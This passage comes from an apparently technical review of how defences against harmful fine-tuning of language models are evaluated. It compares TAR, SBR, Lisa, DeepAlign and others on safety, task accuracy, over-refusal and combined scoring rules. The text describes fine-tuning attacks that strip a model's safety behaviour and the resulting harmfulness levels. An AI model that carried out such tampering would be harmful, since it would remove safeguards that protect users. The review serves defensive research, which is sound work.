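$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The spread from 73% to 82% over five seeds suggests a $\sigma$ of about four percentage points in that extreme case. For a rate near 50%, a single run on 700 prompts would then have a margin of error of about nine points, and averaging over five runs would reduce it to about five points. Adding more prompts to a single run would barely help, because most of the uncertainty would come from differences between training runs.

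## The effect of which performance is counted and how it is weighed

Each comparison of defences covers task performance as well as the harmful score. Estimates of how much a defence reduces performance also differ because researchers measure different kinds of performance and use different rules to weigh it against safety. A defence can appear to have no effect on one test and greatly reduce performance on another, even when both tests use the same model.

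### Four measures of performance

| Measure | Typical test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning accuracy | SST2, AGNews or GSM8K, after training on that task | Damage to abilities outside the task |
| General capability | MMLU-Pro or MT-Bench | Whether the model can still learn a new task |
| Over-refusal | XSTest (harmless prompts that look harmful) | Wrong or garbled answers |
| Coherence | Perplexity of the answers under another model | Fluent answers that are wrong |

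Customers of a fine-tuning service are paying for one task, so they care most about fine-tuning accuracy, while a developer who releases a hardened model for everyone to use cares more about general capability.

Scores on broad capability tests often fall together. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Changes in capability were only weakly related to changes in safety, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other. One broad test therefore summarises the damage from an attack reasonably well, but it may miss damage from hardening a model, which can be less even across capabilities.

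Many papers don't measure over-refusal, although adding safety data often increases it. The calculation also needs some care. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that write code, uses 249 harmless XSTest prompts. A judge labels each answer as full compliance, partial refusal, full refusal or unusable, and the over-refusal rate is

$$\psi = \frac{\text{full refusals}}{\text{all answers} - \text{unusable answers}}.$$

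If 129 of the 249 answers are gibberish and 12 of the other 120 are refusals, the over-refusal rate is only 10% when the gibberish is excluded. Yet at most 108 of the 249 prompts, or 43%, got a proper answer. The paper avoids this problem by reporting partial refusals and unusable answers separately.

Perplexity can detect garbled text but can miss repetitive text. When Hossain's group hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CTRL, the model sometimes just repeated the word "assistant". Such text is easy to predict, so its perplexity under another model would be low, like that of good prose.

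### Why an easy task can hide a cost

SST2 requires only one word of output, and a modern model can probably tell a positive film review from a negative one before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then mostly teaches it the answer format, so a defence that greatly slows learning may have little effect on SST2 accuracy. GSM8K requires several steps of written reasoning, and an error in any step can make the final answer wrong.

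*Safety Anchor* tested the same defences on both tasks. The paper's own method is Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which constrains the model's last internal state before it chooses its next token. The provider picks a few harmful questions as anchors and records this state $h_{\text{ref}}(x')$ in the aligned model at the end of each question $x'$. During fine-tuning, SBR penalises any movement away from the recorded states:

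$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x'_k)\rVert_2^2.$$

The paper normally uses eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$, which adds about 7% to the computation. Even one anchor reduced the harmful score on SST2 from 67.8 to about 6. Constraining the last layer seems essential. When the researchers constrained an earlier layer instead, the harmful score stayed above 50, presumably because the later layers could still turn a safe internal state into a harmful answer.

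The table shows how each defence changed task performance relative to undefended fine-tuning, in percentage points. The model was Llama-3.1-8B and 10% of the data was harmful. DeepAlign is the paper's name for the constraint on opening tokens described earlier. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against a reference model.

| Defence | SST2 | AGNews | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | −0.3 | −1.4 | −10.6 | −5.9 |
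| Booster | −1.7 | −1.2 | −6.6 | −8.1 |
| Vaccine | −2.1 | −1.7 | −7.7 | −7.5 |
| DeepAlign | −1.5 | −1.6 | +5.2 | −10.2 |
| SBR | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +2.0 |

Lisa has the smallest performance loss of the five defences on SST2, where they are within two points of one another, but the largest on GSM8K, where they are almost 16 points apart. A paper that tested only SST2 could accurately report that Lisa barely reduces task performance.

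GSM8K doesn't show every loss in task performance either. DeepAlign did better than undefended training on mathematics but lost accuracy on both classification tasks. *Safety Anchor* attributes this to the short answers in those tasks. A label is little more than the opening tokens, whereas most of a mathematical solution comes later. DeepAlign's largest loss was on AlpacaEval, but that test has only 105 prompts, so a ten-point difference is about eleven answers.

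DeepAlign's gain on GSM8K suggests that ordinary training had damaged some mathematical ability the model already had. To check this, one would need the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, $FA_0$. With that figure, a researcher could calculate what share of the learning survives the defence:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{FA_{\text{defended}} - FA_0}{FA_{\text{undefended}} - FA_0}.$$

A defence that lowers accuracy by one point removes a fifth of what the model learned if ordinary training raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, but only about a fiftieth if training raises it from 50% to 95%. The formula is not useful when ordinary training barely improves accuracy, as seems to have happened when Yang's group tested AsFT on GSM8K.

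*Beyond Average Safety* reports scores for the base model and the aligned model before fine-tuning, which makes this check possible. Its method reduced accuracy only slightly on SST2 and AGNews, even when half the data was harmful.

### What TAR does to a model before any attack

TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated attacks, is the clearest case of a loss in task performance that depends on the test. Its developers had reported a moderate loss on MMLU. Qi and colleagues then ran a wider set of tests on the two versions they had released. All the models tested were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had not been attacked.

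| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

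The second version lost about a sixth of its MMLU score and 94% of its GSM8K score. Qi's group traced the collapse to nonsensical answers. A model can do fairly well on multiple-choice questions by favouring the right letter, even if it can't write a coherent solution. The damage also seems to depend on the prompt, since the score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell much less.

Qi and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2. The perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second. The second version showed less hazardous biology knowledge than the first, but it also answered ordinary biology questions less well. A test of hazardous knowledge alone would not have detected this decline.

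Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. Accuracy was about 45% without a defence and 18% with TAR. Part of the drop was due to format, because the model defended with TAR gave no letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out an option instead. But accuracy rose only to 24% when a language model graded the same answers and accepted this format, so most of the loss was not due to format.

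The timing of the test can also hide a loss of performance. In the same study, hardening with T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3-8B models from about 40% to 8%, which is no better than guessing. The hardened model often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before answering. The original T-Vaccine tests measured usefulness after fine-tuning on a particular task, which may already have repaired some of the damage. Such a test may be adequate for a provider that always fine-tunes before use, but it would not show a developer how the hardened model performs if released as it is.

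Performance dropped by a similar amount with CTRL, but in a control run, the same model trained on the same mixture of data without CTRL's rewriting of the answers did just as badly. The loss therefore came from the data or the training settings, not from the rewriting, which is the part of the method meant to provide safety. Without this control, the drop would look like evidence that safety and capability conflict.

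### Capability lost after an attack

TAR's losses affect every user because they are present at release. SEAM and CTRAP are designed to cause a loss only after harmful training, which can be useful to the developer of an open-weight model. For example, when Hossain's group removed their limit on how much capability a model could lose, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18%, down from 59%, and would probably be little help to an attacker.

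The same collapse would ruin an honest customer's model, so low capability after an attack should count against a defence in a fine-tuning service. It should count in favour of a defence for open weights, but only if the model works well at release and survives harmless fine-tuning.

Weak models can also look safer than they are. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. A hardening method that made a model less competent would lower its harmfulness score in the same way. This does not fully explain TAR's score, because its model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, while the undefended model refused 10%.

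### Averages

Once a researcher has chosen the measures, the simplest way to combine them is to average safety and performance. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* does this for AGNews with

$$\text{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(FA + (1 - HS)\big),$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, undefended training had a harmful score of 0.291 and an accuracy of 0.876, so its average was 0.793. DSIR, which selects training examples whose wording resembles a trusted dataset, had a harmful score of 0.090 and an accuracy of 0.757. Its average was higher, at 0.833, even though it had lost 12 points of accuracy. A customer who wanted news articles sorted correctly would probably disagree with that ranking.

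For other tasks, the same paper replaces accuracy with a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. Its published averages match the ratings divided by 5, so the lowest rating counts as 0.2. A model that refused every request and always got the lowest rating would average $(0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6$, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.539 after undefended training on general instructions. A model that never helps can therefore score higher than one that is often useful and often harmful. Some providers might accept that ranking, but they should choose it deliberately.

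### A worked example on Qwen2.5-7B

*Safety Anchor* also tested the defences on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The table gives averages over the four shares. Accuracy is the fine-tuning accuracy on the 872 test sentences of SST2, although the paper's text calls it "functional accuracy". The last two columns give the score under the averaging rule, on a scale of 100, and the undefended accuracy minus each row's accuracy.

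| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy | Average of safety and accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.95 | 95.27 | 63.2 | – |
| Lisa | 34.78 | 95.27 | 80.2 | 0.00 |
| DeepAlign | 25.03 | 93.87 | 84.4 | 1.40 |
| SBR | 6.10 | 94.44 | 94.2 | 0.83 |

The average ranks DeepAlign above Lisa because DeepAlign's harmful score is almost ten points lower, while its accuracy is only 1.4 points lower. Lisa would rank higher only if a point of accuracy counted about seven times as much as a point of harm. Accuracy and harm are different things, so no weighting of them is neutral.

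Another rule sets a limit on lost performance and then chooses the safest method within it:

$$\min HS \quad \text{subject to} \quad FA_{\text{undefended}} - FA_{\text{defended}} \le c.$$

A cap of one point on lost accuracy excludes DeepAlign, and SBR ranks first. A cap of half a point also excludes SBR, and Lisa ranks first. A cap of 10% of the undefended accuracy, the proportion that *TamperBench* uses, would allow a loss of 9.5 points and exclude no defence. The researcher should choose the cap before seeing the results, based on how much loss the customer can tolerate.

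A cap also sharply separates methods that are nearly equal. DeepAlign's loss of 1.40 points is about twelve sentences out of 872, and SBR's loss is about seven. The standard error of a single accuracy near 95% on this test is about 0.7 points, so either method could fall on the other side of the cap with a different set of reviews.

Changing the task can reverse the result. In the Llama-3.1-8B results, with the same harmful share, a one-point cap excludes DeepAlign and keeps Lisa on SST2 but does the opposite on GSM8K.

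*TamperBench* caps the performance loss from the attack, measured relative to the hardened model, but does not cap the loss from the defence. An attack on TAR's model can lower its 18% accuracy by up to a tenth under this cap, but the earlier fall from 45% to 18% does not count against TAR. Assessing a defence therefore also requires checking the model's capability before the attack.

A third approach is to show the frontier of undominated methods and let readers choose among them, without setting a weight or a cap. One method dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. In the Qwen example, Lisa dominates undefended training, and SBR dominates DeepAlign. Neither Lisa nor SBR dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. Readers then have to decide whether Lisa's extra 0.83 points of accuracy are worth 28.7 more points of harm. Most people would choose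 SBR.

A frontier that plots each defence as a single point can still be unfair, because most defences have a parameter that trades safety against performance. On Llama-3.1-8B and SST2, raising SBR's $\lambda$ from 50 to 200 lowered its harmful score from 5.8 to 4.1 and its accuracy from 94.2% to 92.9%. Varying such a parameter traces a curve, and a method that seems dominated at one setting might not be at another.

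SBR's inventors produced all of these figures. They ran Lisa, Vaccine and Booster at the settings each method's inventors recommend, which may not suit this model and amount of training. The worked example omits Vaccine because its row seems to contain a copying error. Three of its four harmful scores and their average are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average doesn't match the scores in the row.

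SBR's small loss of accuracy is plausible because its penalty applies only to harmful questions, while DeepAlign's applies to the customer's own examples. But the four tasks don't measure over-refusal. The researchers argued that harmless requests lie far from the anchors by comparing harmful questions with film reviews from SST2, but harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

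### TamperTest's integral over training

The rules so far use scores from the end of training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose following a model throughout the attack instead. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Their tamper resistance integral is

$$TRI = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

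Safety is the error rate on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. Each model was tested every 100 steps during 500 steps of full fine-tuning, with 100 questions per benchmark, and the results were averaged over four kinds of attack data. The published scores are below 1, so the whole attack evidently counts as one unit of time.

Multiplying the safety and capability scores at each step gives a model credit only when it is safe and capable at the same time. Suppose a model has perfect safety and zero capability for the first half of the attack, and the reverse for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. But the integral of the product at each step is zero, because one of the two scores is always zero.

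TAR came last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Guessing among four options would give an error rate of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 0.25, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Part of its apparent safety would then come from the same incoherence that lowered its capability. Averaging the two figures would give 0.53, which hides the problem much more than the product does.

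But the product also penalises the kind of collapse in capability that a developer of open weights may want. For example, two hypothetical models both start with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.6. Halfway through the attack, the first model's capability falls to 0.25 while its safety stays the same, so its integral is 0.32. The second model's capability stays the same, but it recovers some hazardous knowledge, which lowers its safety to 0.55, so its integral is 0.39. The second model scores higher although it is more useful to the attacker. The integral suits someone who wants the model to remain usable throughout the attack, which is closer to the honest customer's position.

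The published ranking also does not show that latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states during training, helps. Llama 3 hardened with this method scored 0.321, just above the undefended baseline's 0.316, but the baseline was Llama 3.1, a different model. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that halving the batch size changed the baseline's score by 0.022, over four times the hardened model's lead. TAR's deficit is far too large to be explained by such differences.

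### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts every method from the same model and uses the same task data, harmful examples and amount of training. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) shows why the amount matters. With 1,000 training examples, RepNoise had a harmful score of 29.9 and an accuracy of 37.0%. Undefended training on the same examples gave a harmful score of 16.2 and an accuracy of 39.9%, so RepNoise was worse on both. Undefended training on 2,500 examples gave a harmful score of 63.2 and an accuracy of 46.4%, and comparing RepNoise with that run instead would suggest that it improves safety but lowers accuracy.

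The undefended baseline should have sensible settings, including a gradual warm-up, and every method should get a similar amount of tuning. When Hossain's group tuned two hardening methods on three models each, the loss of capability shrank in five of the six cases. Booster's loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8. Comparing a carefully tuned new defence with older ones at their default settings partly measures the difference in tuning. If a hardening method adds training data, another baseline should use the same data without the defence, as in the CTRL control.

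The judge, the test prompts and the rules for reading answers must be the same for every method, and the attacker should get the same search budget against each. For open weights, the researcher should test capability at release, after harmless fine-tuning and after the attack, because a higher score is better at some of these points and worse at others. For a fine-tuning service, at least one task should be hard enough that ordinary training clearly improves the model.

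The results should include the scores before fine-tuning, the scores without the defence, over-refusal and the share of unusable answers, with the spread over repeated runs. An average harmful score can hide a few prompts on which a model has become very dangerous, so *Beyond Average Safety* also reports how harmful the answers are at a chosen percentile of prompts. Akram and colleagues argue against relying on a single combined score, because providers may care about different aspects of safety. A paper can still give an average, a cap or an integral if it also reports the separate scores and explains its weights or limits. A provider with different priorities can then apply its own rule without repeating the experiment.
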